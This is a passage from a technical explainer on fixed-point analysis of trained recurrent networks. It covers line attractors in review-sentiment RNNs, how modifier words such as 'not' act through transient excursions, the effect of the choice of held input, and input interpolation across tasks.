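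Another of their tasks shows how a search for stable points can miss a memory. The reward size was 1 or 10 and stayed the same for blocks of five trials, so the network had to remember the current size while it waited. In an example network, the state settled in a different place for each size, as if there were two fixed points. The two places stayed distinct for at least 65 steps, the longest wait in the training data. With no further input, however, the state eventually left one place and moved to the other, the only true fixed point. Running the network until it stops therefore finds only one of the two places it uses during the task.

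### Text has no silent gaps

A network that reads reviews has no gaps between inputs to return it to the zero-input system, so zero needs a different justification.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues' main example is a network trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They found about 500 approximate fixed points at zero input, which lie along a line. The line points in nearly the same direction as the readout weights, so the state's position along it corresponds to a classification. Positive words push the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it.

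To find out how long the effect of a word lasts, they converted each eigenvalue into a time constant:

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

A mode's time constant is the number of words after which a contribution has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. It was around 1,000 for the slowest mode and around 100 for the next two. By the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, the slowest mode retains about 84% of the first word's contribution, and a mode with a time constant of 100 retains about 17%. Few modes can therefore carry evidence from the beginning of a review to the end.

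The network never receives a zero input, but there is some evidence that it operates near this line. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started it from states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps, and often changed little even at the start. The linear approximation around the nearest fixed point also predicted the next state with an error of around 10%. But these errors accumulated over a review, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

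Linearising around the average word embedding instead didn't change the results, which the authors found unsurprising because the average was within 0.008 of zero. But even a small offset can matter, because a slow mode accumulates constant input. Over 175 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 multiplies a constant input by about 160. An offset of 0.008 in the direction the mode responds to could therefore have as much effect as a single input of size 1.3 at the end of the review. The unchanged results are better evidence for using zero input than the average's closeness to zero.

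Another justification is that zero stands in for a word that carries no evidence. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) found that, in networks trained on artificial texts, a neutral word barely moved the state on average. With three categories, the slow points form a triangle in a plane instead of a line, and they let the network keep its position when no new evidence arrives. However, adding up evidence this way ignores word order, so it doesn't explain how a network handles modifiers such as "not".

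The case for zero input is weaker for networks that sort short requests to a voice assistant. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) sets the input to zero on the grounds that the system then evolves without external energy. This describes the zero-input system but doesn't show that the network relies on its dynamics to sort requests. The requests had seven possible purposes, and in one 16-unit network the final states formed seven clusters, yet the search found only three stable points. The network's answer depends on the state after the last word. The task doesn't require that state to stay fixed under zero input, so there is no reason to expect one stable point per answer.

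### What "zero" refers to

The number zero has no special status in a network with biases. Take the update

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $b$ is the bias. Now subtract a constant $c$ from every input, so that the network receives $\tilde{x}_t = x_t - c$, and change the bias to $\tilde{b} = b + Uc$. Then

$$W h_{t-1} + U\tilde{x}_t + \tilde{b} = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b$$

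The network passes through the same hidden states and gives the same outputs. But $\tilde{x} = 0$ now means $x = c$, so a search at "zero input" is for fixed points of a different frozen system. The same change works in gated networks if each gate has a bias that can absorb its share of the shift.

A bias acts as a constant input, so a network with a bias still receives input when its other inputs are set to zero. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) shows that, in the networks it studies, the hidden state $h = 0$ is always a fixed point if the activation function has no bias, but can't be one if the bias is positive.

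Recoding the input can change what a search at zero input finds. The self-exciting unit of the previous section has two stable points at $u = 0$, so it can store one bit. Suppose someone recodes its input as $\tilde{u} = u - 0.6$ and adds 0.6 to its bias. A search at $\tilde{u} = 0$ now finds a single fixed point, at 2.58, where the unit has no memory. Each result is correct for the input used in that search. If the unit receives $u = 0$ between pulses, the search in the new coding should hold $\tilde{u}$ at −0.6.

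(Recoding the inputs before training is another matter, because training may then lead to a different network.)

An analyst who reports using "no input" may mean any of the following:

| Input held constant | Meaning | After recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Every input channel is 0 | Refers to a different input |
| Padding token | The filler that brings short texts to a common length | Same token, new numbers |
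| Null observation | The input when nothing happens in the task | Same event, new numbers |
| Average input | The mean over a chosen set of inputs | Same average, new numbers |

In the flip-flop task, the null observation is the zero vector. So is the average input, if positive and negative pulses are equally common. In the moving-average task, a pulse can have a value of 0, and the network must distinguish it from no pulse. If the last two pulses were 0.2 and 0.6, the correct output is 0.4. A new pulse of value 0 changes it to 0.3, whereas no pulse leaves it at 0.4. Sussillo and Barak therefore gave the network a second input that is 1 during every pulse and 0 otherwise. The null observation is then [0, 0], and a pulse of value 0 is [0, 1].

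An average input may never occur in the task. In the always-rewarded task of Hennig and colleagues, a trial lasts about 28 steps and contains one odour and one reward of size 1, so the average input is roughly [0.04, 0.04]. Holding it constant would expose the network to a faint odour and a faint reward at every step, which never happens in a trial. For text, the average also depends on whether it is taken over the vocabulary, which counts "the" once, or over running text, which counts "the" every time it appears. The running-text average is closer to what the network receives.

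Depending on the software, the padding token may have a learned vector or a vector fixed at zero, or the network may skip the padded steps altogether. If the network processes padding after a short text, the padding vector is the input that stays constant for longest, and the fixed points for that input show where the state is heading when the network gives its answer. The fixed points for zero input show this only if the padding vector is zero.

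The null observation need not be zero, even in a laboratory task. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) analyses a network trained on 15 tasks, in which a fixation signal is 1 while the network must remember a stimulus and 0 while it responds. As this signal was varied between the two values with the other inputs held constant, the network's fixed points changed. Near 1, the network had a ring-like family of fixed points that stores the stimulus. At 0, it had a single stable fixed point, so a search with the fixation signal set to zero would miss the fixed points that store the stimulus.

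## What do modifier words reveal that the zero-input fixed points miss?

A network that only adds up evidence along a line can't distinguish "not bad, good" from "not good, bad", because the words are the same and each moves the state by about the same amount wherever it appears. Maheswaranathan and colleagues recognised this limit in their account of the line attractor. On Yelp reviews, their gated networks were about two percentage points more accurate than a model that only counts words, and they guessed that some unknown mechanism handled phrases such as "not bad". A year later, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found such a mechanism off the line of zero-input fixed points, in regions where the state stays for only a few words at a time.

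Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's main network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), whose learned gates control how much of its old state each unit keeps. It classified 95.84% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points when they shuffled the words within each review. Adding up evidence along a line can't explain this loss.

The loss from shuffling probably overstates what the network gains from word order. A bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores order, reaches 93.57%, and shuffling left the GRU somewhat below that. Shuffling breaks up phrases like "not bad", but it also creates false ones by putting "not" in front of words it didn't modify. The gap between the two models on intact reviews is a fairer estimate, at 2.27 points, or about 900 of the roughly 40,000 test reviews.

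### Why adding up words can't produce negation

The linear approximation around a fixed point can't capture negation, whatever its eigenvalues are, because in a linear system the contributions of the words add up. If "not" changes the output by $n$, "good" by $g$ and "bad" by $b$, then "not good" changes it by $n + g$ and "not bad" by $n + b$. Adding "not" therefore shifts both outputs by the same $n$, but it should lower the output for "good" and raise it for "bad".

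Two units are enough to produce negation if one of them controls how the other responds to its input:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 - 2m_{t-1})\,v_t, \qquad m_t = 0.8\,m_{t-1} + z_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the sentiment of the current word, 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and $z_t$ is 1 if the word is "not" and 0 otherwise. The unit $s$ keeps a running total, which is the output. The unit $m$ goes up by 1 at each "not" and then loses a fifth of its value per step. Right after "not", $m$ is 1 and the factor $1 - 2m$ is −1, so "good" lowers the total by 1. If a neutral word comes between them, $m$ is 0.8 and "good" lowers the total by 0.6.

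At zero input, this network's fixed points form the line $m = 0$, with any value of $s$. Linearising there gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0.8, and an input Jacobian in which "good" raises $s$ by 1 and "not" raises $m$ by 1. In this linear system, the deflection caused by "not" decays without reaching the output. An analyst who looked only at the fixed points would find a line attractor and conclude that "not" has no effect on the output.

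A first-order expansion around a zero-input fixed point omits the mixed second derivative, which measures how the response to an input changes with the state. An analyst can recover it by changing the state and recomputing the input Jacobian, whose entry for "good" goes from 1 at $m = 0$ to −1 at $m = 1$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo took this approach. Changing the held input and recomputing the recurrent Jacobian would also work. Its entry from $m$ to $s$ is 0 at zero input and −2 with "good" held on.

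### A toy language with two modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first tried the idea on an artificial language where they knew what every modifier should do. Ordinary words such as "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome" have sentiments of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. There are two modifiers. "Extremely" doubles the sentiment of the next word, and "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four. The researchers trained networks on random sequences of 50 words to output the running total of sentiment after each word. "Extremely good" adds 2 to the total, and "not the the good" subtracts 1.

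A GRU trained on this language again had a line attractor at zero input. Words like "good" and "bad" moved the state along the line, and the modifiers pushed it off the line. The state stayed off for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", which is how long each modifier's effect was supposed to last. To predict a word's effect from a state off the line, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo expanded the update in the input alone, around zero input. The predicted change in the output averaged about 92% of the true change.

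The fixed points did help explain how long each modifier's effect lasted. At the fixed points nearest to the deflected states, the recurrent Jacobian had a very fast-decaying mode that matched the deflection caused by "extremely" and an oscillating pair of modes that matched the one caused by "not". An oscillation suits an effect that lasts four words and then stops, because plain decay would weaken it from the first word. Deleting the fast mode's part of the deflection left "extremely" with essentially no effect on "bad". Deleting the oscillating pair's part did the same to "not", even when neutral words separated it from the word it modified.

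### Screening 10,000 words

Real reviews don't come with a list of modifiers, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched for words that change how the network responds to other words. They took the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp reviews and treated each one as follows:

1. Start from a fixed point $h^*$ on the line attractor.
2. Feed in the word for a single step, which takes the state to $h^{\text{mod}} = F(h^*, x^{\text{mod}})$.
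3. Return the input to zero and compute the input Jacobian at $h^{\text{mod}}$.
4. Subtract the input Jacobian at $h^*$, also taken at zero input.
5. Measure the size of the difference by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In symbols, the difference is

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} - J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)}$$

The network receives each word as a vector with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else, so each column of the input Jacobian approximates the effect of one word. The difference between the Jacobians before and after the candidate modifier approximates how the modifier changes the effect of every word in the vocabulary. In the two-unit network, $\Delta J^{\text{inp}}$ for "not" has only one nonzero entry, the −2 for sentiment.

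Most words hardly changed the Jacobian, but a few changed it a lot. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo counted a word as a modifier if the norm of the change exceeded 0.1. They call this threshold arbitrary but report that the results don't depend much on it. The words above it include "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning", which few people would call modifiers.

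The screening may have selected some of the odder words because the norm counts changes in every unit's response to every word, whether or not the readout uses those changes. The screening can also miss modifiers, because it feeds in one word at a time from one point on the line. It would miss a word that changes the meaning of the next word only in combination with another.

### Reading a barcode

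The norm shows that a word changes the processing of other words, but not in which direction. For the direction, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated how much the modifier changes each later word's immediate effect on the output:

$$\text{barcode}^{\text{mod}}(x) = w^{\top}\, \Delta J^{\text{inp}}\, x$$

Here $w$ holds the readout weights and $x$ is the later word. They did this for 200 words, the 100 most positive and the 100 most negative according to a separate bag-of-words classifier. The resulting row of 200 numbers is the modifier's barcode.

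The barcode of "the" is close to zero for every word, so "the" barely changes the meaning of the word after it. "Extremely" has positive values for positive words and negative values for negative words, which makes both kinds stronger. "Not" has the opposite signs. Its effect is particularly strong on negative words, so the network has not simply learned to multiply every sentiment by −1.

### Excursions of a few words

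A modifier works only while the state is away from the line. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed in "extremely" or "not" and then only padding tokens, the state left the line and returned over the next 5 to 10 steps. (The Jacobians are for zero input, which is the same as padding only if the padding token adds nothing to the network's input.) These transient excursions are easy to overlook because they run in directions that a plot of the network's two main dimensions of activity doesn't show.

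The excursions of different modifiers lie mostly in one plane. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the states that followed all the modifier words. Two directions, both at right angles to the line attractor, accounted for 96.2% of the variance. They call the plane of these two directions the modifier subspace. The states that follow negators such as "not" and "never" are in one part of it, and those that follow intensifiers such as "extremely" and "very" are in another.

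The deflection decays with an average time constant of 2.6 words along one direction and 4.3 along the other. After 5 words, about 15% of the deflection remains in the faster direction and 31% in the slower one. After 10 words, 2% and 10% remain. Most of a modifier's effect therefore falls on the next few words, which agrees with human annotators' estimates of how far a negation reaches.

The two directions have similar barcodes, so they seem to differ mainly in how long deflections along them last. Some words are exceptions. The word "stars" responds only to deflections in the faster direction, and "zero" and "five" deflect the state only in that direction. This suits phrases such as "zero stars" and "five stars", in which the number matters to the next word and to little else. It also explains why the screening picked out "zero".

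### Taking the modifier subspace away

If the excursions produce the modifiers' effects, preventing them should stop the network from using modifiers without harming its ability to add up sentiment. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this by removing the hidden state's component in the modifier subspace after every step, using a three-dimensional subspace for this experiment instead of a two-dimensional one. A plain positive review, a version with "not" and "don't", and a version with "extremely" and "definitely" then produced nearly the same output, while the response to the plain review hardly changed. Accuracy over the whole test set fell by as much as it had under shuffling.

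Removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect, but this is a weak comparison because three random directions in a large network carry little of its activity. A stricter control would have removed directions with as much activity as the modifier subspace. The plain review is more convincing evidence, because the network still classified it correctly with the modifier subspace removed.

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, found signs of negation without holding the input constant. They recorded the hidden states of a GRU as it processed film reviews and fitted a single matrix that maps each state to the next. One of the matrix's eigenvectors responded to phrases such as "not bad" and "terribly wrong". This response doesn't show that the network depends on that direction. The matrix also reflects the average effect of the inputs,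 many of which may have been padding, because every review was padded to 1,000 words and fewer than 2% are longer than 800.

Naiman and Azencot also report four eigenvalues above 0.99, whereas they describe the fixed-point analysis of Maheswaranathan and colleagues as finding a single dominant one. The results differ less than this suggests, because that analysis also found two further modes with time constants of around 100 words, which correspond to eigenvalues of about 0.99.

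Similar experiments suggest that large language models, which are transformers, process negation differently from recurrent networks. A recurrent network receives "not" before the word it negates, so it has to keep the negation in its state. A transformer can attend to "not" when it processes the negated word. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that two such models then mostly build a representation of the whole negated phrase. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, removed a shared "negation" direction from another model's activity and restored the un-negated answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

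### The first and last words of a review

The modifier subspace also explained why training had set the network's starting state far from the line attractor, even though the network stores its running total on that line. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo computed a barcode for the starting state and found that it resembled the barcode for "extremely". The network thus begins each review as if it had just processed an intensifier, and gives extra weight to the opening words.

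Removing only the starting state's component in the two-dimensional modifier subspace lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points on the test reviews and 0.23 on the training reviews, or 68 and 1,150 fewer reviews classified correctly. Removing two random dimensions made no difference. A fixed-point search would have missed the starting state, because it is not a fixed point and the network soon leaves it.

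The last words of a review also get extra weight, but for a different reason. A word like "awesome" at first changes the output by more than the network eventually stores, and the surplus takes about 50 words to disappear, so it is still present when a review ends soon after the word. Adding 50 padding tokens to every review gives the surplus time to decay, and doing so lowered performance by 0.05 points on the test set (20 reviews) and 0.2 on the training set (1,000 reviews).

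Linearisation around the zero-input fixed points does reveal this surplus. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced it to two modes of the recurrent Jacobian with time constants of about 7 and 20 words. Unlike the effect of "not", the surplus is additive, so each word contributes its own regardless of the words before it. An analysis that kept only the slowest mode, rather than all of them, would miss the surplus.

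### Rebuilding the mechanism in a word-counting model

In the two-unit network, the response to sentiment changes in proportion to $m$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo checked whether a similar rule describes the GRU. They approximated its input Jacobian after a modifier by

$$J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^{\text{mod}},\,0)} \approx J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h^*,\,0)} + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left((h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)^{\top} m^p\right) A^p$$

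Each $m^p$ is a direction in state space, and each $A^p$ is a fixed matrix that gives the corresponding change in the response to every word. The dot product measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in that direction. As the state returns to the line, the product shrinks and the modification fades. With one, two and three terms, the approximation captured 83%, 96% and 98% of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifier words.

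This approximation suggests a way to improve the bag-of-words model. A modifier can switch on an extra set of weights for the words that follow, whose strength decays exponentially. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained several such models with 400 modifier words. The fuller versions have three extra sets of weights, and some versions also treat the beginning and end of a review as modifiers.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
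|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With beginning and end effects, own weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With modifiers, beginning and end, all with own weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM, another gated network | 95.05% | 91.59% |
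| Vanilla recurrent network, without gates | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the fullest model closes about 90% of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU. Modifiers with their own weights do better than modifiers that only rescale the ordinary weights, as the "stars" example suggests. After modifiers are included, the beginning and end effects add 0.23 points, close to the 0.22 points of test accuracy that the GRU lost in the two experiments on first and last words.

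The match in accuracy doesn't prove that the GRU works like the fullest model, because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. The projection experiment is stronger evidence. The result also depends on the dataset. On IMDB film reviews, the GRU is only 0.16 points better than the bag of words, and the fullest model outperforms the GRU by more than a point.

### The network that didn't learn "not"

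Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the main analyses on an LSTM and found very similar barcodes and excursions, and a similar modifier subspace. The vanilla network had no clear modifier subspace. Shuffling the words barely affected this network, and it responded to "awesome" or "awful" in much the same way whether the word followed "not", "extremely" or no modifier. On Yelp, it was less accurate than the bag-of-words model.

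They suspect that the vanilla network failed because it is hard to train, not because it is incapable of using modifiers. The form of its input Jacobian supports this. For the update $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, the input Jacobian at zero input is

$$J^{\text{inp}}\big|_{(h,\,0)} = \text{diag}\left(1 - \tanh^2(Wh + b)\right) U$$

The state can strengthen or weaken each unit's response to a word, but it can't reverse the sign. Negation is still possible if different units push the output in opposite directions. Suppose "good" raises the output through some units and lowers it, more weakly, through others. If "not" drives the first group close to saturation, the second group has the larger effect and "good" lowers the output. A gated network can implement negation more directly, because its gates multiply one function of the state and input by another.

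Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors in both vanilla and gated networks, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. A line attractor at zero input therefore doesn't show whether a network can handle a phrase like "not bad".

The task also affects how much an analysis of the line alone misses. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* studied networks that sort news articles by topic, and found that a word such as "football" moved the network's state in much the same way wherever the state was. Few words change which topic the next word indicates, so learning modifiers would help a network little on this task.

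### Zero input, but a different state

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo kept the input at zero throughout their search for modifiers, both when finding fixed points and when computing input Jacobians on and off the line, and varied the state. The mechanism is in the zero-input dynamics away from the fixed points, so the fixed points alone miss it. Running the network without input shows how an excursion decays, and the input Jacobian along the way shows how it changes the effect of the next word.

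The line attractor found with zero input can't explain "not bad", but searching again with "not" held constant would find the wrong states, because "not" lasts only one step in a review. If the network received "not" at every step, the deflections would accumulate, in the linear approximation, to $1/(1-\lambda)$ times a single one, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words correspond to eigenvalues of about 0.68 and 0.79, so the state would settle roughly three to five times as far from the line as one "not" takes it.

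The Jacobian at that distant point would be misleading. In the two-unit network, holding "not" on takes $m$ to 5, so the factor $1 - 2m$ becomes −9. An analyst would conclude that "good" after "not" lowers the total by 9, when it lowers it by 1. A GRU would not go that far, because its units saturate, but then the Jacobian would describe a saturated network. The toy language never produces such states, because "not" never follows another "not" within four words.

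The fixed point's position along the line would be even further off. If "not" carries a little negative sentiment of its own, holding it as a constant input pushes the state towards the negative end at every step. With a time constant of 1,000 words, like that of the slowest mode in the earlier Yelp network, the fixed point is about 1,000 times as far along the line as a single "not" would move the state. A review of average length made up entirely of "not" would move the state only about 16% of the way there.

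## When must the task's own input be held on?

The word "not" lasts for one step of a review, so holding it constant creates a situation that never occurs in the task. Other inputs last much longer. A command that sets the pace of a movement may stay on throughout it, and in a memory task the signal to keep waiting lasts as long as the delay. While such an input is on, the network runs as a frozen-input system (apart from noise), and each value of the input defines a different system.

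If the task needs the input to change how the state moves, the analyst has to hold that input on. With the input held at zero, the sustained input would enter only through the linear term, $J^{\text{inp}}\Delta x$. A constant input to a linear system moves the fixed point but leaves the recurrent Jacobian the same, so states would approach, leave or circle the new fixed point exactly as they did the old one.

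### A fixed point for every frequency

The sine-wave generator of Sussillo and Barak is such a task. The network has 200 units and one input, and it must output a sine wave of amplitude 1. The input takes one of 51 constant values between about 0.25 and 1.25, and each value sets a frequency between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per second, so one cycle takes about 10 to 63 seconds. During training, Sussillo and Barak started each oscillation by driving the network with a sine wave of the right frequency, but the trained network needed only the constant input.

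They ran a separate search under each command, starting from states on the oscillation that the command produces. Each search found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and this point exists only while its own command is on. (At the few low frequencies with a second fixed point, they analysed the central one.)

Each central point repels in two directions and attracts in the other 198. The two repelling directions belong to a pair of complex eigenvalues, $a \pm i\omega$ with $a > 0$. In the linear approximation, a state near the fixed point circles it at $\omega$ radians per second, while its distance from the point grows as $e^{at}$. Sussillo and Barak compared $\omega$ with the commanded frequency and found that the two agreed very well for all 51 commands.

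The oscillations run far from the fixed points, so it isn't obvious that this should work. To check, Sussillo and Barak measured the terms of the Taylor expansion along the oscillations. The linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term on all 51 oscillations.

The equations show why the command has to be on. In this report's notation, the network follows

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + W\tanh(h) + Bu + b$$

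where $u$ is the command and $B$ its weights. The recurrent Jacobian at a fixed point is

$$J^{\text{rec}} = -I + W\,\text{diag}\left(1-\tanh^2(h^*)\right)$$

The command doesn't appear in this expression, so it can change the frequency only by moving the fixed point to where the units respond more or less steeply. An expansion around a single command has a single Jacobian, so it predicts the same frequency for all 51 commands. Holding the input at the average command would give roughly the middle frequency every time. Zero would be a worse choice, since it lies outside the range of commands used in training.

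### What stops the oscillation from growing

In the linear approximation the oscillation grows without limit, so the nonlinearity must stop the growth at some amplitude. Marraffa and colleagues analysed a 100-unit sine-wave generator under constant input and found a limit cycle, a closed orbit that attracts the states around it. The cycle lies on a two-dimensional surface that extends from the unstable fixed point along its two repelling directions. They fitted a two-variable model to the motion on this surface. For a command of 1.9 Hz, the model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. The surface and the motion on it vary smoothly with the command.

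A simple oscillator shows when the eigenvalues predict the frequency of a limit cycle. Let $r$ be the distance from the fixed point and $\varphi$ the angle around it:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = ar - r^3, \qquad \frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \omega - br^2$$

The frequency is $\omega$ near the fixed point and $\omega - ab$ on the limit cycle, where $r^2 = a$. With $\omega = 0.3$ and $b = 1$, the eigenvalues overestimate the limit cycle's frequency by about 3% if $a$ is 0.01 and by 50% if $a$ is 0.1. The eigenvalues give a good estimate if the fixed point is only mildly unstable, or if the frequency hardly depends on the amplitude.

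Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested whether other kinds of network solve the task in the same way. They trained 2,880 networks per task, using vanilla networks and three gated architectures, each with two activation functions, three sizes and several strengths of regularisation. For the sine-wave task, they left out LSTMs with rectified linear units, which trained poorly. When searching for fixed points, they held an input on if it specified a trial's condition, as the commanded frequency does, and set it to zero if it varied during the trial, as the pulses of the 3-bit flip-flop do.

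Maheswaranathan and colleagues found one fixed point per command, in the middle of the oscillation, with one mildly unstable oscillatory mode. The mode's frequency generally matched the command. They attribute the small differences, which depended on the architecture and the activation function, to the higher-order terms of the expansion. The term $ab$ in the simple oscillator is an error of this kind. The architectures differed much more in the shape of their activity than in the arrangement of their fixed points.

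Commands in these networks range from 0 to 1, and 0 specifies the slowest sine wave. A search at zero input would therefore find the fixed point of one real task condition. In Sussillo and Barak's network, the same search would examine a condition that never occurs.

### Three input conditions in one trial

A sine-wave generator's command input stays constant for a whole trial. In Driscoll and colleagues' tasks, the input changes a few times per trial and is constant in between, so the network passes through several frozen-input systems in one trial.

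Their networks have 20 inputs. One is a fixation signal, which is 1 while the network must withhold its response and 0 when it should respond. Four inputs carry two stimuli, each a direction on a circle, coded by its sine and cosine. The other 15 are rule inputs, one per task, and the one for the current task is 1 throughout the trial. Two of the three outputs give the direction of the response, and the third indicates whether the network is still fixating.

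In the MemoryPro task, the network sees a direction, remembers it after it disappears, and then responds in the same direction. Driscoll and colleagues first trained a 256-unit network on this task alone. They searched for fixed points under the input of each task period:

| Task period | Fixation | Stimulus | Fixed points | Where the state goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 1 | Off | A central point and a ring around it | To the central point |
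| Stimulus | 1 | On | Different for each stimulus | Towards the point for this stimulus |
| Memory | 1 | Off | The same as in the context period | To the ring |
| Response | 0 | Off | A ring that affects the output | Along with the ring, to the matching response |

The context and memory periods have the same input, so they must have the same fixed points. The state behaves differently in each period because it starts from a different place. Before the stimulus, it settles at the central point. The stimulus then drives it away from the centre in a direction that depends on the angle shown, and when the stimulus ends, the state moves to the nearby part of the ring. An analyst could not tell from a list of the fixed points which ones the state approaches in each period.

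The lengths of the periods also matter. Driscoll and colleagues varied them at random, between 200 and 1,600 milliseconds for the memory period, so that a network could not predict when the input would change. They report that this simplified the fixed points. If the delay had always been the same length, a network could have used a moving state to keep time.

### A ring that turns towards the output

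The network must hold the direction in memory without responding early. During the memory period, the ring lies in dimensions that don't affect the output. When the fixation signal goes to 0, the ring rotates into dimensions that do, and the remembered direction appears in the output.

A state with four dimensions is enough to picture this. Suppose the readout ignores the first two and reports the last two. If the ring is tilted by an angle $\beta$, the fixed point for a remembered direction $\theta$ is

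$$\big(\cos\beta\cos\theta,\ \cos\beta\sin\theta,\ \sin\beta\cos\theta,\ \sin\beta\sin\theta\big)$$

The output is $\sin\beta$ times $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. When $\beta$ is 0, the network stores $\theta$ but its output is zero, and when $\beta$ reaches 90 degrees, the output is the full response. The points keep the same order around the ring throughout this rotation, so the network retains its memory of $\theta$.

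Two separate searches, one at each value of the fixation signal, would find two rings but couldn't show that one turns into the other. Driscoll and colleagues therefore searched at a series of inputs in between,

$$(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{memory}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{response}}$$

with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. This is input interpolation. In MemoryPro it only lowers the fixation signal from 1 to 0, because the other inputs are the same in both periods. They found an approximate ring attractor at every step, turning gradually, and concluded that the memory and response periods use the same ring.

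A lesion experiment gives some evidence that the turn matters for behaviour. In a network trained on 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster of units that is active in delayed responses, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the lesion hardly moved the fixed points of the stimulus period, but in the response period the ring no longer turned far enough towards the output. Because the lesion removes everything those units do, it doesn't isolate the effect of the turn.

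### Opposite responses from a shared ring

MemoryAnti has the same stimuli as MemoryPro, but the correct response is in the opposite direction. Driscoll and colleagues trained one network on both tasks and interpolated between the two rule inputs, one task period at a time.

During the stimulus period, they found two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them at every intermediate rule input. The unstable point moved smoothly as the rule input changed, and this sent the state to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti, although no fixed point appeared or vanished. The context-dependent network of Marraffa and colleagues changes its answer in the same way.

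From then on, the network uses the same ring for both tasks, and the position on it represents the direction of the response. A stimulus at 30 degrees in MemoryPro and one at 210 degrees in MemoryAnti lead to the same part of the ring. The network has applied the rule before the memory period begins, so the later periods can be the same for both tasks.

To test whether small networks share fixed points only because they lack the capacity for separate ones, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks almost ten times as large, without noise. These networks also shared fixed points, though the arrangement of the points differed between networks.

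### Testing whether two tasks share a mechanism

A network trained on 15 tasks can have hundreds of fixed points under a single input, and all of them may move when the rule changes. Comparing the complete lists is therefore impractical. Driscoll and colleagues followed one point per input instead:

1. Mix the two task inputs in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, in steps of 0.05.
2. Hold each mixture constant and search for its fixed points.
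3. Run the network from the start of the context period with the mixed rule input, and record the state at the end of the task period of interest.
4. Take the fixed point closest to that state as the relevant fixed point.
5. Measure how far the relevant fixed point moves from one mixture to the next.
6. Record the largest real part among its eigenvalues, to see whether its stability changes.

They count the mechanism as shared if the relevant fixed point moves smoothly and the dynamics around it stay about the same, and count the two mechanisms as distinct if they detect a bifurcation.

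(Their update is a discretised version of a continuous-time equation. A real part below 1 means that the fixed point is stable in the continuous-time equation. For the discrete update itself, the magnitude must be below 1, which is slightly stricter.)

ReactCategoryPro and ReactCategoryAnti passed the test. In both tasks the network receives two directions in sequence and must classify each as below or above 180 degrees. In ReactCategoryPro it responds if the two fall in the same category, and in ReactCategoryAnti it responds if they fall in different categories. Both tasks therefore require it to categorise the first stimulus. An unstable fixed point pushes the state away from the boundary between the categories, and this point moved smoothly from one task to the other and stayed unstable throughout.

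For this pair, Driscoll and colleagues departed from step 4 and followed the closest unstable fixed point, because it seemed more relevant to the decision. The closest fixed point overall was stable. The tasks shared both points, so the choice didn't affect the conclusion, but it does show that the closest fixed point isn't always the most informative.

DelayAnti and ReactPro failed the test. DelayAnti requires a response opposite to the stimulus after a delay, and ReactPro requires an immediate response towards it. The relevant fixed point moved a long way between two neighbouring mixtures, and its largest eigenvalue crossed the stability threshold. The two tasks' states at the start of the stimulus period were also far apart, and the trajectories that followed overlapped little.

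This negative result makes the positive ones more convincing. If every pair of tasks in the same network passed the test, passing would show only that $F$ is smooth.

### What interpolation leaves open

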